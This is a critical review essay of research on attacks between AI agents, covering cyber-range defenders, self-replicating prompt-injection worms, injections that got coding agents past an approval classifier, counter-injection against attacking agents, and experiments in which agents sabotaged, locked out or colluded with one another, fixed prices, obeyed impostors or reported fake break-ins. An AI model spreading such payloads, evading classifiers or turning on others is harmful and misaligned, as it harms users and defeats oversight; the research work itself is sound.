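- When the attacker was stuck with AgentDojo's original attacks, it fell from 40.4% to 4.5% within three rounds and eventually reached zero.
- When the defender was frozen, it rose from 27.3% to 66.2%.

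The figure of zero is the most reassuring, but it came from the easiest test. *CoDeL* reports that a defender soon learns all it can from a fixed set of attacks, and the later rounds add little.

A falling attack success rate is more impressive when the attacker is also learning, but it has two possible explanations. The defender may have become harder to beat, or the attacker may have settled on a few kinds of attack and stopped finding new ones. One way to tell which happened is to test the trained defender against an attacker it did not train with. We also learn little from joint training about how either side adapts during an attack, because the models' weights change between rounds, not during an intrusion.

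### Contests on working machines

In a capture-the-flag contest, competitors break into computers to find hidden pieces of text called flags. In the attack-and-defence version, each team also protects its own machine. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 such matches between teams of AI agents on Hack The Box, a commercial platform. Both teams had 15 minutes and identical vulnerable machines. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, all running Claude Sonnet 4. A team lost points if the services on its machine went down.

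The defenders fixed at least one vulnerability in 54.3% of the 46 team performances, while the attackers got into the opposing machine in 28.3%. This gap doesn't establish an advantage for defence, because a defender can fix one vulnerability while leaving others open, and can break the machine in the process. Only 23.9% of the defenders fixed something while keeping every service fully available, and only 15.2% also had no intruder. Neither figure differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3%.

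Balassone and colleagues present this as evidence against the view that AI gives attackers the advantage. I think "evidence" is too strong a word.

Finding no difference in 46 performances doesn't show that the two sides are equal. The margin of error on the comparison with 23.9% runs from a 14-point advantage for defence to a 22-point advantage for attack. The result also depends on which achievements are compared, since fixing one hole is much easier than keeping every intruder out.

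The matches are even weaker evidence of how the two sides affected each other. Twelve of the 23 were draws, and most often neither team captured a flag or lost a service. When an attack failed, Balassone and colleagues sometimes couldn't tell whether the defence had stopped it, the attacker had missed the vulnerability, or the attacker had done nothing. People also had to redirect the agents. Hack The Box closed this part of its platform in June 2025, so nobody can repeat the matches there. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) describes similar 20-minute contests on ten machines, but between different models.

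### A defender inside the cyber range

Several of the same researchers moved to larger networks in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that an ordinary cyber range has a fixed solution, which AI attackers will eventually find every time. They argue that adding an AI defender that works during the attack should keep the test hard, because better models will improve both attacker and defender.

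Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran an attacker alone in a network and then again with a defender present. Opus 4.6 was the attacker in every defended run. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model that a company can run on its own hardware. On MHBench, they used one network of six machines and one of 30, with a flag on each machine and a 60-minute limit. They tried three placements for the defender.

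| Placement of the defender | Flags taken, 6 machines | Flags taken, 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| No defender | 6 | 20 |
| On one important machine | 4 | 18 to 21, depending on the machine |
| A separate defender on every machine | 0 | 0 |
| One defender in control of every machine | 0 | 0 |

A defender on one machine did little because the attacker went around it. On the small network, the defender secured one web server, and the attacker got in through a second server with the same flaw. The large network had ten servers with that flaw. One defender there locked itself out of the server it was protecting, which also kept the attacker out of that server but left the other nine open.

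These results don't match the paper's abstract, which puts the attacker's success rate against defenders at 0–55%. Against defenders on a single machine, the attacker took 67% of the flags on the small network and 60% to 70% on the large one. The 55% appears to come from a different experiment, in which the attacker took six machines instead of 11. The introduction also describes the attacker's success falling from 100% to 0% on both networks, but the undefended attacker took only 20 of the 30 flags on the large network.

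The scoring also overstates the defenders' performance. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues credit the defence with every flag the attacker failed to take, including the ten it failed to take with no defender present. In one run the attacker took 21 flags, one more than it had without a defender, and the defence still scored 30%.

The zeros also need careful interpretation, because the MHBench scores count only flags and can't distinguish a good defence from one that shuts down the network. On the large network, both successful placements blocked so much traffic that every server became unreachable, even though the defenders' instructions stated in capital letters that keeping services available was critical. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses the term "fake defense success" for cases where an attack fails only because the defender's fix broke the service. In *RvB*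 (2026), a system of repeated games between attacking and defending agents, the defender has to restart the service after each fix and check that it still works.

It is also unclear how much the two sides interacted in these runs. The defenders finished their initial work within about 15 minutes, while an attacker facing no defender needed 22 minutes to take its first flag on the large network and 29 on the small one. The defenses may therefore have been in place before the attacker could test them. A fixed script that applied the same settings might have done just as well, and without that comparison we can't credit the result to the defenders' ability to react.

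The zeros also weaken the argument that a live defender keeps the test hard. Opus and alias2-mini both defended perfectly with the two broader placements, although alias2-mini took no flags as the attacker. A test on which two such different models both get full marks is too easy for defenders, which is the problem Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues set out to solve for attackers.

### How new passwords reached the attacker

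The most informative runs took place on two larger networks from CYBER RANGES, a company that supplies exercises to armed forces and governments. Here the defender had a 30-minute head start, a map of the network, administrator passwords and access to the monitoring system. The attacker had to discover the network for itself.

One network imitates a technology company with about 20 machines. With no defender, the attacker took control of 11 of the 13 machines it found, in 4 hours 11 minutes. It didn't need to exploit any software flaws, because default passwords, reused passwords and the company's own administrative tools were enough. When Opus defended the network, events took a different course:

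1. The defender changed the passwords throughout the company's domain, the central system that manages its Windows accounts. The old passwords stopped working.
2. The defender made these changes by sending commands to the company's machines. The monitoring system logged the commands, with the new passwords in readable form.
3. The defender forgot to change the factory password on the monitoring system itself.
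4. The attacker logged in to the monitoring system with the factory password, searched the logs and found a domain administrator's new password.
5. With that password, the attacker copied the stored credentials of every account in the domain. It also used the company's monitoring tools to run commands on six machines.

Changing the passwords was a sensible precaution, and a test that checked only whether the old ones still worked would have counted it as a success. But the defender wrote the new passwords into the log, a problem that a test without a defender couldn't have revealed. The wholesaler's security agent could make a similar mistake by recording its new rule for suspicious invoices where the email assistant can read it and repeat it to a fraudster.

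Still, the defender's action wasn't the only cause. When alias2-mini defended the same network, it changed no passwords, and the attacker found an older administrator password in the same monitoring data. So the monitoring data already exposed a password, and the Opus defender replaced that old password with a new one. The obvious next experiment, which none of the reported runs tried, is to repeat the run with a new password on the monitoring system and everything else the same.

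Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say that the Opus defender tripled the time to compromise, to 12 hours 9 minutes, and cut the number of captured machines by 45%, from 11 to six. Both figures are shaky, partly because they ran the undefended attack twice and used the attacker's better run for the comparison. In the other run, the attacker also captured six machines, in about five hours, after some workstations crashed. The delay also looks much smaller if we count the theft of the domain's credentials as the moment of compromise, since they date that theft to hour 4.5 of the defended run.

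The alias2-mini defender noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Opus, but this didn't help it much. It started 66 parallel agents, most of which worked on the wrong things, and in the fourth hour it locked itself out of its own machine. The attacker captured 11 machines in 4 hours 45 minutes, about the same as with no defender, so detection speed was a misleading measure of defense in this case.

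The other network joins a healthcare provider to a government agency and has about 15 machines. Without a defender, the attacker took five sessions and about 48 hours to capture all of them. The Opus defender used its head start to remove malware left from an earlier intrusion and to tighten the firewalls. It detected the attacker 32 minutes after the first scan and shut it out 16 minutes later. The attacker spent the next six hours disguising its address, looking for other routes and writing its own tools, but captured nothing. In some experiments, blocked attackers also attacked machines outside their assigned targets.

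This result may be partly due to the network rather than the adaptive Opus defender. On the same network, alias2-mini also kept the attacker to zero machines, over 4 hours 39 minutes, while doing almost nothing useful. It put its firewall rules on its own computer and watched a part of the network that the attacker never reached. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute alias2-mini's result mainly to strong passwords and other protections already in place. But the network didn't always hold by itself, since the attacker captured three machines in an undefended session of about four hours.

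The attacker was also probably noisier than a skilled human would be. It set off thousands of alerts despite instructions to work slowly and quietly, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues accept that their results probably overstate how well the defenders detect intruders. They also seem to have run most of the defended conditions only once, although they say the defenders vary too much between runs for single runs to be enough.

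## How does a compromise spread from one agent to another?

In the cyber ranges, attackers moved between machines by using stolen passwords. A compromise can also move between AI agents as ordinary text, because agents read one another's output and may act on it. There are four main routes, and the hypothetical wholesaler is open to all of them:

- **Messages.** The compromised email assistant writes to the billing agent, which follows an instruction in the message.
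- **Shared memory.** The assistant saves a fraudulent email in a store that other agents search, and one of them retrieves it weeks later.
- **Shared files.** An agent edits a document or a piece of code that others will open. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes AgentHopper, a demonstration that spread between AI coding assistants through code repositories.
- **Delegated tasks.** An agent that plans work hands a corrupted task to another agent, which carries it out because taking tasks from the planner is its job.

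A compromise in memory or files can outlast the conversation that put it there, like the false account number in the wholesaler's supplier record. Any of these routes can carry a bad instruction from one agent to the next. To spread further without the attacker's help, the instruction must also get each agent that reads it to pass it on. Researchers call such text self-replicating, and call its harmful or unwanted part the payload.

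### Three demonstrations from 2024

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, built a self-replicating email called Morris II. It targets email assistants that store incoming mail and search it for relevant messages when writing a new one. The attacker sends one email, which the assistant stores. When the assistant later retrieves that email, it copies the attacker's text into its outgoing message and adds private information from the user's other mail. The recipient's assistant stores this message in turn, so the attack can spread again without anyone clicking on anything.

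About one in five of the emails that the assistants generated compromised a new assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that this rate comes from one configuration in a laboratory test, which used 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees. It adds that the work shows such a worm is feasible, but that nobody has observed one on public email systems. *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) reports that the attack still worked on Falcon3, an open model newer than those the attack was designed for.

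Cohen and colleagues also built a defence that compares the model's input with its output. A worm has to copy itself, so the two look unusually alike. The defence caught every worm in their tests, including previously unseen kinds, and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless cases. A worm that reworded itself at each step would presumably be harder to catch this way.

In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) spread an attack through an image instead of an email. Their agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, a model that reads both pictures and text, and chatted in random pairs. In each chat, one agent chose a picture from its album and asked a question about it, and the other agent answered and saved the picture. Gu and colleagues altered a picture so that nearly any agent holding it would choose it and then produce a specific harmful sentence. They put the picture in the album of one agent in a group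 of 256. By the 16th round of chats, about 90% had produced the sentence, and by the 24th nearly all had. Written instructions to spread the sentence infected no agents in this setting.

In the best-known result, the picture reached almost all of a million agents in about 30 rounds. The experiment started with 1,024 infected agents to reduce computation, although the paper's opening figure describes it as starting with one. By the paper's formula, starting with one would have added at least 14 rounds. This doesn't change the conclusion much, because the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the population.

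In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) showed that written instructions can spread from one agent to another. They tested teams in which one agent reads an email, web page or PDF and the others refine its output in turn. A self-replicating instruction succeeded about 20% less often when each agent saw only part of the message history than when all of them saw everything. An instruction that didn't replicate rarely got past the second agent. The more capable GPT-4o was better than GPT-3.5 at ignoring the attack, but once compromised it copied and executed the instruction more accurately, so attacks on GPT-4o succeeded more often overall.

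Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs, each with its own memory. An infection that began with one agent reached every agent in a town of 10 after about 4.7 turns, and every agent in a town of 20 after about 6.3. This happened only when the infecting text also manipulated GPT-4o, which rated the importance of each memory, into giving it ten out of ten. Without that manipulation, GPT-4o rated the text 1.94, the agents stopped retrieving it, and the infection died out after about three turns.

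The defences worked much better together than alone. Labelling each message with the name of the agent that wrote it cut the attack success rate by only 5%. Putting a special symbol into agents' messages stopped every attack at first, but 76% succeeded once Lee and Tiwari designed a way round it. The label and the symbol together stopped all the attacks. But Lee and Tiwari wrote the attacks by hand, and accept that automatically generated ones might get through.

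### Mind viruses and thought viruses

Anderson's August 2026 article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, cites two 2026 studies as work on how bad ideas spread between agents. The studies have confusingly similar names but are by different teams. In one, agents persuade each other openly, while in the other the influence is hidden.

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied the open kind in *Mind Viruses*. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that makes an agent act in ways that pass it on. They created one by having a language model rewrite candidate texts over several rounds and keeping those that spread best.

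In their first experiment, six agents worked on a shared list of programming tasks. One agent started out infected with an idea and could only send private messages. The others counted as infected only if their memory files clearly advocated the idea at the end. A harmless idea, the love of whales, spread among agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and among those built on Gemini 3 Flash. In one run with Claude Haiku 4.5, agents wrote whale-translation software and recruited others to help. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread among agents built on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those built on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

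In this experiment the first agent did much of the spreading, so Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested a chain of one-on-one encounters. An infected agent meets a clean one, and they exchange messages for ten turns each. The experimenters then erase the conversation, leaving the agents only their files, and any newly infected agents go on to meet clean ones. Four payloads contained instructions to act, ranging from saving an advert for a cryptocurrency to deleting a user's files. All four kept spreading along the chain, at a fairly steady rate after a small early drop.

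An agent was much more likely to infect the next one if the payload was in its identity file, which the harness loaded into its standing instructions every time the agent woke. These agents succeeded 55% of the time, while agents that had saved the payload in another file succeeded 17% of the time, mostly because they never mentioned it. Preventing agents from rewriting their own standing instructions might therefore slow the spread considerably.

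The simplest and most effective mitigation was a paragraph warning about self-spreading ideas, which Papadopoulos and colleagues added to the clean agents' identity files. Infections nearly stopped. The warning worked even against new payloads developed to beat it, and some warned agents persuaded the infected agent to delete its payload. A company would also need to know whether warned agents start to reject legitimate requests from their colleagues.

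Payloads spread less under other conditions. Agents with work to do often forgot to pass the payload on, and agents that believed they were on a social network trusted strangers less. Spread also depended on the model, and a model's resistance to one payload was evidently a poor predictor of its resistance to another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread a payload even when it was in the model's own identity file, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to the action payloads as Claude Haiku 4.5, though both had resisted the idea of AI dominance.

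Papadopoulos and colleagues consider mind viruses a real but currently limited threat. They failed to get a purely text-based one to spread on a local imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. On the real Moltbook they found several attempts to spread one, but no sign of great success. They also point out that agents in today's coding teams often share a machine, so an attacker who controls one of them may have no need to infect the rest. That will change if companies give different agents different permissions, as the wholesaler does.

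In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) studied how a compromise can spread covertly between agents. Language models have odd associations between unrelated things, so a model told to love a certain three-digit number may also become more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal. The researchers told the first of six agents to love such a number and share its enthusiasm. Each agent then talked to the next in line. The researchers discarded the few conversations that mentioned the target animal, so a filter searching for that animal would have found nothing in the rest.

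The bias reached the last agent but weakened on the way. On average over ten such numbers, the first agent named the lion 427 times as often as a model with no special instructions, and the sixth and last agent named it about three times as often. Talking about any number also shifted the answers, so random numbers are a fairer baseline. Against that baseline, the increase was about 20-fold for the first agent and twofold for the sixth. Weckbecker and colleagues tested ten animals, and the last agent differed significantly from the random-number control for only three of them.

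The effect on truthfulness was much smaller. Under neutral instructions, the model correctly answered 78.7% of questions about common misconceptions. The third agent in a chain scored 73.8% after a conversation about numbers chosen to make it less truthful, and 74.2% after one about numbers chosen to make it more truthful. Nearly all of the drop therefore came from something other than the hidden message, perhaps the strange conversation itself. The conference version of *Thought Virus* replaces "Viral Misalignment" in its subtitle with the more modest "Spreading Subliminal Biases".

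### An epidemic model

Epidemiologists summarise how fast a disease spreads with the reproduction number R, the average number of others that one case infects when nobody else has the disease yet. For agents, we can write:

R = contacts before reset × chance of transmission per contact

A reset here means anything that removes the payload. Erasing the conversation doesn't count if the payload survives in a file.

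Suppose each infected agent contacts eight others before someone resets it, and each contact has a 0.2 chance of passing on the payload. The 0.2 is close to the rate that Cohen and colleagues found per generated email, and the eight is an assumption. Each infected agent then infects R = 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 others on average. Those infect 2.56 more, and the tenth generation has about 110, provided there are plenty of clean agents left to infect.

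Growth slows as clean agents run out. Let *z* be the share of a large population that the payload eventually reaches. If contacts are random and agents can't catch the payload again after a reset, the infected agents make R*z* successful transmissions for every agent in the population. Some agents receive several and others receive none. The chance of receiving none is exp(−R*z*), so

*z* = 1 − exp(−R*z*)

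For R = 1.6, the solution is about 0.64, so the payload reaches 64% of the agents. If a defence halves the chance of transmission to 0.1, R falls to 0.8 and large outbreaks stop. One infected agent then leads to an average of five infected agents, including itself. Halving the number of contacts, for instance by resetting agents twice as often, would work just as well.

The 64% applies only to outbreaks that don't die out early. With R at 1.6, about 30% do, and the first agent has a 17% chance (0.8⁸) of infecting nobody. A tester who ran the experiment once and saw the payload stop spreading might credit a defence for a result that was due to chance.

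The outcome also depends on whether agents can be reinfected after a reset. Gu and colleagues assume that they can be, immediately. In their model, an infected agent asks the questions in half of its chats, infects its partner in those chats with chance β, and recovers with chance γ in each round. R is therefore β ÷ (2γ), and the infection dies out if R ≤ 1. Above that threshold, the infected share settles at 1 − 1/R. For R = 1.6, 37.5% of the agents are infected at any given time, so the wholesaler could keep cleaning its agents one by one without ever eliminating the infection.

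Papadopoulos and colleagues express the same threshold differently. A payload with chance *p* of transmission tends to spread if each infected agent meets more than 1/*p* others. Two contacts would be enough at the 55% they measured for payloads in the identity file, while six would be needed at 17%.

### Where the model fails for AI agents

In the model, the payload and its chance of transmission are fixed. But agents often paraphrase a message, which can change both its instructions and how well it spreads. One payload in *Mind Viruses* originally praised American technological dominance, but several agents later it had become a note about the agents' dependence on their Linux computers. The payloads that drifted kept spreading about as well as before, so a count of infected agents would not have shown that the original idea was gone. The payloads that kept their meaning were mostly those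 that told agents to copy them word for word.

Rewriting can also help the attacker. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a proof-of-concept worm, tested in a contained virtual network, that uses a language model to plan a new attack for each machine and revise the plan when it fails. The worm's chance of success depends on the target and on what it has already tried, so a value of *p* measured on one kind of machine could be badly wrong for another.

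An experiment can measure both kinds of change by saving the text at every step, testing whether it still causes the original harm, and rerunning the step with the original wording to see which version spreads better. It would have to record transmission and harm separately, because in some of the failed attacks in *Agent Smith*, the picture kept passing from album to album while fewer and fewer agents produced the harmful sentence. ACIArena's index of spread measures only the two ends of a chain, so it could not show where such a change happened.

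Copies of one model share their weaknesses, so a payload's results against different copies are not independent. Suppose one payload in five works on every copy and the other four never work. The average chance of transmission is still 0.2 and the average R is still 1.6, but a fifth of the payloads reach practically every agent and the rest reach none, so no outbreak ends at 64% of the agents. An experimenter could detect this by testing many payloads several times each and looking at the spread of outcomes as well as the average.

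Using several models should help if a payload works on only some of them. If half of the agents in the worked example ran an immune model, only four of each infected agent's eight contacts could catch the payload, and R would drop to 0.8. However, when Gu and colleagues split a population evenly between two models, a picture designed to work on both still infected nearly all of the agents. The benefit of using several models therefore depends on how hard it is to make one payload that works on all of them, which researchers can test by changing the mix of models.

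Random mixing also describes a company poorly, because the topology (which agents can reach which others) is not random. Suppose the only path from the email assistant to an agent that can make payments has three steps, with one contact at each. If the payload has a 0.2 chance of passing each step, it reaches the payment agent 0.8% of the time, far below 64%. But a single agent that talks to everyone could spread a payload widely even if most agents have few contacts.

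The evidence on how topology affects spread is mixed. Two results suggest that fewer connections are safer: in the coding experiment, payloads spread much less when the first agent could reach only one other, and Lee and Tiwari found less spread when agents saw less of one another's messages. But Weckbecker and colleagues state in one place that errors spread less in densely connected groups and in another that they spread less in sparse ones, citing the same earlier study for both. The effect may depend on whether extra connections bring more copies of the payload or more agents that correct it. Spread between agents is probably the easiest of the failures to study, because an experimenter can change only the connections and keep the agents, tasks and payload the same.

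Several agents can also be compromised without infecting each other. Anderson distinguishes spread between agents from spread through a shared environment, such as a web page or code repository that many agents read. One poisoned file could compromise 50 agents in an afternoon. This would look like a fast outbreak, but with no transmission between agents, there would be no reproduction number (R) to reduce, and blocking their messages would not help. An experiment can distinguish the two by blocking the agents' messages in one run and their access to the shared file in another.

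It is hard to tell whether contact with other agents changed an agent or it was already inclined to misbehave. Anderson raises this doubt about the hidden message board that a group of OpenAI agents shared in 2026, since agents would probably have found it only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. Researchers could settle the question in a testbed by randomly choosing which agents see the messages.

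No testbed can measure the number of contacts before a reset, which depends on how companies deploy and clean their agents, so that number has to come from records of real systems. The transmission rates measured so far come from payloads that researchers made with fairly basic methods. Papadopoulos and colleagues say that more targeted methods might succeed where theirs failed, so an R below 1 in their kind of test doesn't guarantee an R below 1 against a determined attacker.

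## Can an attacker become a target, or a bystander an attacker?

An agent that catches a payload and passes it on is both a victim and a carrier, so its role changes during the attack. Attackers and defenders can change roles too. A security agent has to read suspicious emails, logs and code to do its job, and an attacking agent has to read whatever its target sends back, so prompt injection can work on both. Agents with ordinary jobs can also start sabotaging one another even when nobody has attacked them. The test environments compared earlier can't show these role changes properly, because their designers decide beforehand who attacks and who defends.

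### Defenders turned against their users

In July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf showed that an attacker could turn two popular coding agents against their users. Their attack, Friendly Fire, appears in *Double Agents* (2026), a set of publications from the AI Now Institute, an independent research institute. They added prompt injections and a malicious program to a copy of an open-source library, then asked Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to test the library's security, a use that both companies advertise. The agents ran the malicious program, which let the attacker run commands on the user's machine.

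Both agents were in a mode where a command needs the user's approval only if a second AI model doesn't classify it as safe. This command ran without the user's approval. Milanov and Khlaaf designed the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it also worked unchanged on Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In some runs, the newer Claude models detected something wrong with the added files but still ran the program. The AI Now Institute reports repeated success but gives no success rate, so the work shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would fail.

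Like David C, the AI Now Institute doubts that language models can ever separate data from instructions, so it doesn't expect better models to solve the problem. It advises against letting any agent read untrusted material while it can run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems. It doesn't consider human approval enough, since people who have to approve many commands tend to stop checking them. It also warns that sandboxes, which limit what a program can reach, have flaws of their own. Friendly Fire didn't include a sandbox escape, so it doesn't test this warning.

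Taken literally, this advice rules out the wholesaler's security agent, which reads logs full of outsiders' words and can suspend other agents. That may be the right conclusion, but one successful attack isn't enough evidence for it, because a security agent that attackers can occasionally hijack may still stop more attacks than it lets in. To find out, an experimenter would have to run the same attacks with and without the agent and compare the damage, including any the agent causes.

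### Attackers attacked by their targets

Defenders can also exploit an agent's weakness to prompt injection. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) presents Mantis, a defense system that does this. It runs decoy services that look easy to break into. An agent that breaks into one is probably hostile, so Mantis sends it hidden instructions. These either lead the agent to open its own machine to the defender or trap it in an endless set of fake folders.

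Pasquini and his co-authors tested Mantis on three attacking agents, mainly with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents captured the flag in 134 of 150 runs without Mantis and in under 3% of runs with it. Mantis achieved its own goal in about 95% of the runs that used it. The target machines were very easy to break into, which was sensible because the attackers might have failed on harder machines even without Mantis.

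However, Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026) report in *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* that injections like those in Mantis are mostly ineffective against modern models. They replaced the hidden instructions with a subtler deception and tested it on six recent models in reconstructions of ten open-source attacking tools. The attacking agent ran the defender's code in 176 of 180 runs. In the other four, the model refused to start the attack. In ten of the 12 tools they studied, a defender whose code had run could go on to take over the operator's own machine.

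One of those ten tools was CAI, whose maker, Alias Robotics, had already studied the problem. In *Cybersecurity AI: Hacking the AI Hackers via Prompt Injection*, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025) tried 14 kinds of injection on CAI, ten times each, and hijacked the unprotected tool in 128 of 140 attempts. They also report a "100%" success rate, which is the share of injection kinds that worked, not the share of attempts.

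Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning then added four layers of protection: isolation from the operator's machine, a filter on web responses, a block on writing suspicious scripts, and checks on what enters and leaves the model. After that, none of the 140 attempts succeeded. But they had designed them with these attacks in mind, so the result is weak evidence that the protections would stop an attacker who adapts. They also describe the protections as fragile. Pasquini and colleagues later compromised CAI under test rules that required any optional protections to be turned on.

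Other tools have held up better against a different counter-attack. In *AgentTrap*, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) built a decoy that adapts its replies to the attacking agent's behaviour and tries to make the agent reveal its API key, the credential that gives access to the operator's account with a model provider. They tested the decoy against eight attacking tools, running each tool three times with each of two models. The decoy obtained the key in nine of the 48 runs, all with CAI or PentestAgent. With those two tools, it obtained the key in all six runs that used the less capable Flash version of DeepSeek V4 and in three of the six that used the Pro version.

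The reasons for the failures are more useful than the overall rate of 18.8%. In three tools, the model recognised the request as an attempt to steal the key and refused. A fourth tool, Strix, ran its commands in a sandbox that had no access to the key, so the key would have been safe even if the decoy had fooled the model. In their study, Pasquini and colleagues could hijack Strix's agent, but they found no reliable way to steal its secrets or reach the operator's machine.

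This supports Pasquini and colleagues' proposal to design each tool as if an attacker already controlled the agent. The part that runs commands should hold no secrets and have as few privileges as possible. It should communicate with the rest of the tool only through narrow channels, and a filter that the agent can't change should limit which outside addresses it can contact. They accept that a hijacked agent could still do some harm within these limits, and say they know of no reliable automatic way to stop attackers from poisoning its memory.

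This proposal and the AI Now Institute's advice both assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model, but they differ mainly on whether isolation will hold. The AI Now Institute doubts that a sandbox can contain the damage in critical systems, while Pasquini and colleagues think a careful design can. Strix is encouraging, but it is only one tool, and neither study gave an adaptive attacker long to look for a way out of it.

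A deceived attacker may also report a success that never happened. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), an attacking agent presented a planted fake secret as genuine on 30 of 120 tasks, and on 20 of those 30 it had no working exploit. A tester who relied on the attacker's report would have counted these as break-ins.

### A conflict that nobody ordered

In all of these cases, somebody set out to exploit an agent. In *Emergent cyber behavior when AI agents become offensive threat actors*, Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, distinguishes this risk from the risk that an agent itself acts as a threat. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment on how ordinary agents can become threats to one another.

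Anthropic assigned three copies of the same Claude model to translate one Python program, each into a different programming language. Each copy worked from its own virtual machine, and the program ran on a fourth. Because their target languages differed, the copies couldn't all succeed, and at first none of them knew that the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic did 120 runs with each model.

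Nobody told the agents to attack, but Anthropic consistently saw what it calls a "turf war", whichever model it used. The agents quickly began to treat each other's changes as deliberate obstruction. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that kept shutting down competing programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. In many runs, one agent ended the conflict by locking the others out. In other runs, some agents gave up and refused to escalate.

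The models differed greatly in how the conflict ended. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, meaning all three agents agreed to stand down or settle the matter another way. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours. Agents tended to make peace when they worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. They left written apologies, removed their malicious code and asked a human to step in.

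The 98% describes only how the runs ended, so it leaves out any harm done earlier. In some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent first won by force, then reversed what it had done and joined a truce. On a company's live system, the lockout could have done damage before the agent reversed it.

A truce can also leave users without what they asked for. In several runs, copies of Mythos 5 agreed to hold a contest to see which programming language performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions, which was far better than sabotage but gave the users no say.

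Agents can do similar damage without being in conflict. In another experiment, Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they flooded the system with automatic requests, up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117. An operator would have trouble telling this from a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker overloads a system so that others can't use it.

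Anthropic attributes failures of this sort partly to how alike the agents are. Copies of one model share habits and weaknesses, so if one makes a bad choice, the others may make it too. Anthropic expects agents to vary more in real use, where they will have different histories and won't all be Claude.

The victim can also be someone outside the group of agents. When Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers and gave them a private channel, the agents explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list. Each agent was told only to maximise its own profit, but customers would have paid higher prices as a result.

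### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) studied agents that dealt with people as well as with each other. Its six agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to memory, tools and messaging. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents could use email, chat on Discord, run commands without restriction and rewrite their own instructions. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers interacted with them and tried to make them fail. The paper presents 11 case studies, nearly all of them failures, and several attacks that the agents resisted.

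In the case closest to a change of roles, a researcher persuaded Ash, an agent that belonged to someone else, to follow a shared rulebook that the researcher could keep editing. Under the edited rules, Ash tried to get other agents to shut down, removed people from a Discord server and sent emails without permission. It also shared the rulebook with another agent without being asked.

Ash refused about half the time at first. The researcher then reworded the rules, sometimes in response to Ash's reasons for refusing, and eventually got it to comply every time. Ash, the target of this attack, then started attacking others. A test that stopped at the first refusal would have missed both the compliance and the later attacks.

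In other cases, agents harmed their owners while trying to help somebody else. Ash disabled its own email program to protect a stranger's secret, though the email containing the secret stayed in the online mailbox. After a researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages, they kept replying for about an hour. When a researcher pretended to be Ash's owner, Ash recognized the impostor in a channel where it could see the earlier conversation, but in a new private channel it believed the impostor and deleted its own memory and instructions when asked.

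The agents did resist some attacks. One refused to send other agents a message designed to spread an attack among them. Two others correctly rejected an email in which a researcher, posing as their owner, said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. But they checked the claim by asking the owner's Discord account, which an impostor would have controlled if the claim had been true. They also took each other's agreement as confirmation. The same reasoning could have led them to trust an impostor who really had taken over the accounts.

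Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, not to estimate how often they do. *ClawSafety* (2026) likewise describes their study as a source of failure types, in contrast to its own measurements of failure rates. Shapira and colleagues had no control condition and did not document every unsuccessful attempt. People started most of the agents' actions, and the agents rarely used the features that let them act on their own. The study is therefore good evidence that people can turn one agent against others, but weak evidence that agents turn on each other unprompted.

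### Did the experimenters provoke the conflict?

One objection is that the researchers' set-ups produced these failures. Anthropic gave three agents conflicting orders and enough power to lock one another out, and did not tell them that other agents were present. Shapira and colleagues did not follow OpenClaw's security advice that its agents are not meant for several users and that strangers should not have direct access to them. A more careful set-up might have prevented many of the failures.

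Anthropic answers that behaviour it had seen in a real deployment inspired the test, though it doesn't describe the incident. It also expects agents to increasingly share codebases and markets. Its scenario is easy to imagine in an ordinary company. Two managers at the wholesaler could unknowingly give their agents incompatible instructions about the supplier records.

The differences between models also count against the objection. Anthropic put every model in the same situation, but Mythos 5 nearly always made peace and Sonnet 4.6 usually didn't. The situation may explain why a conflict started, but it can't explain why some models made peace so much more often than others.

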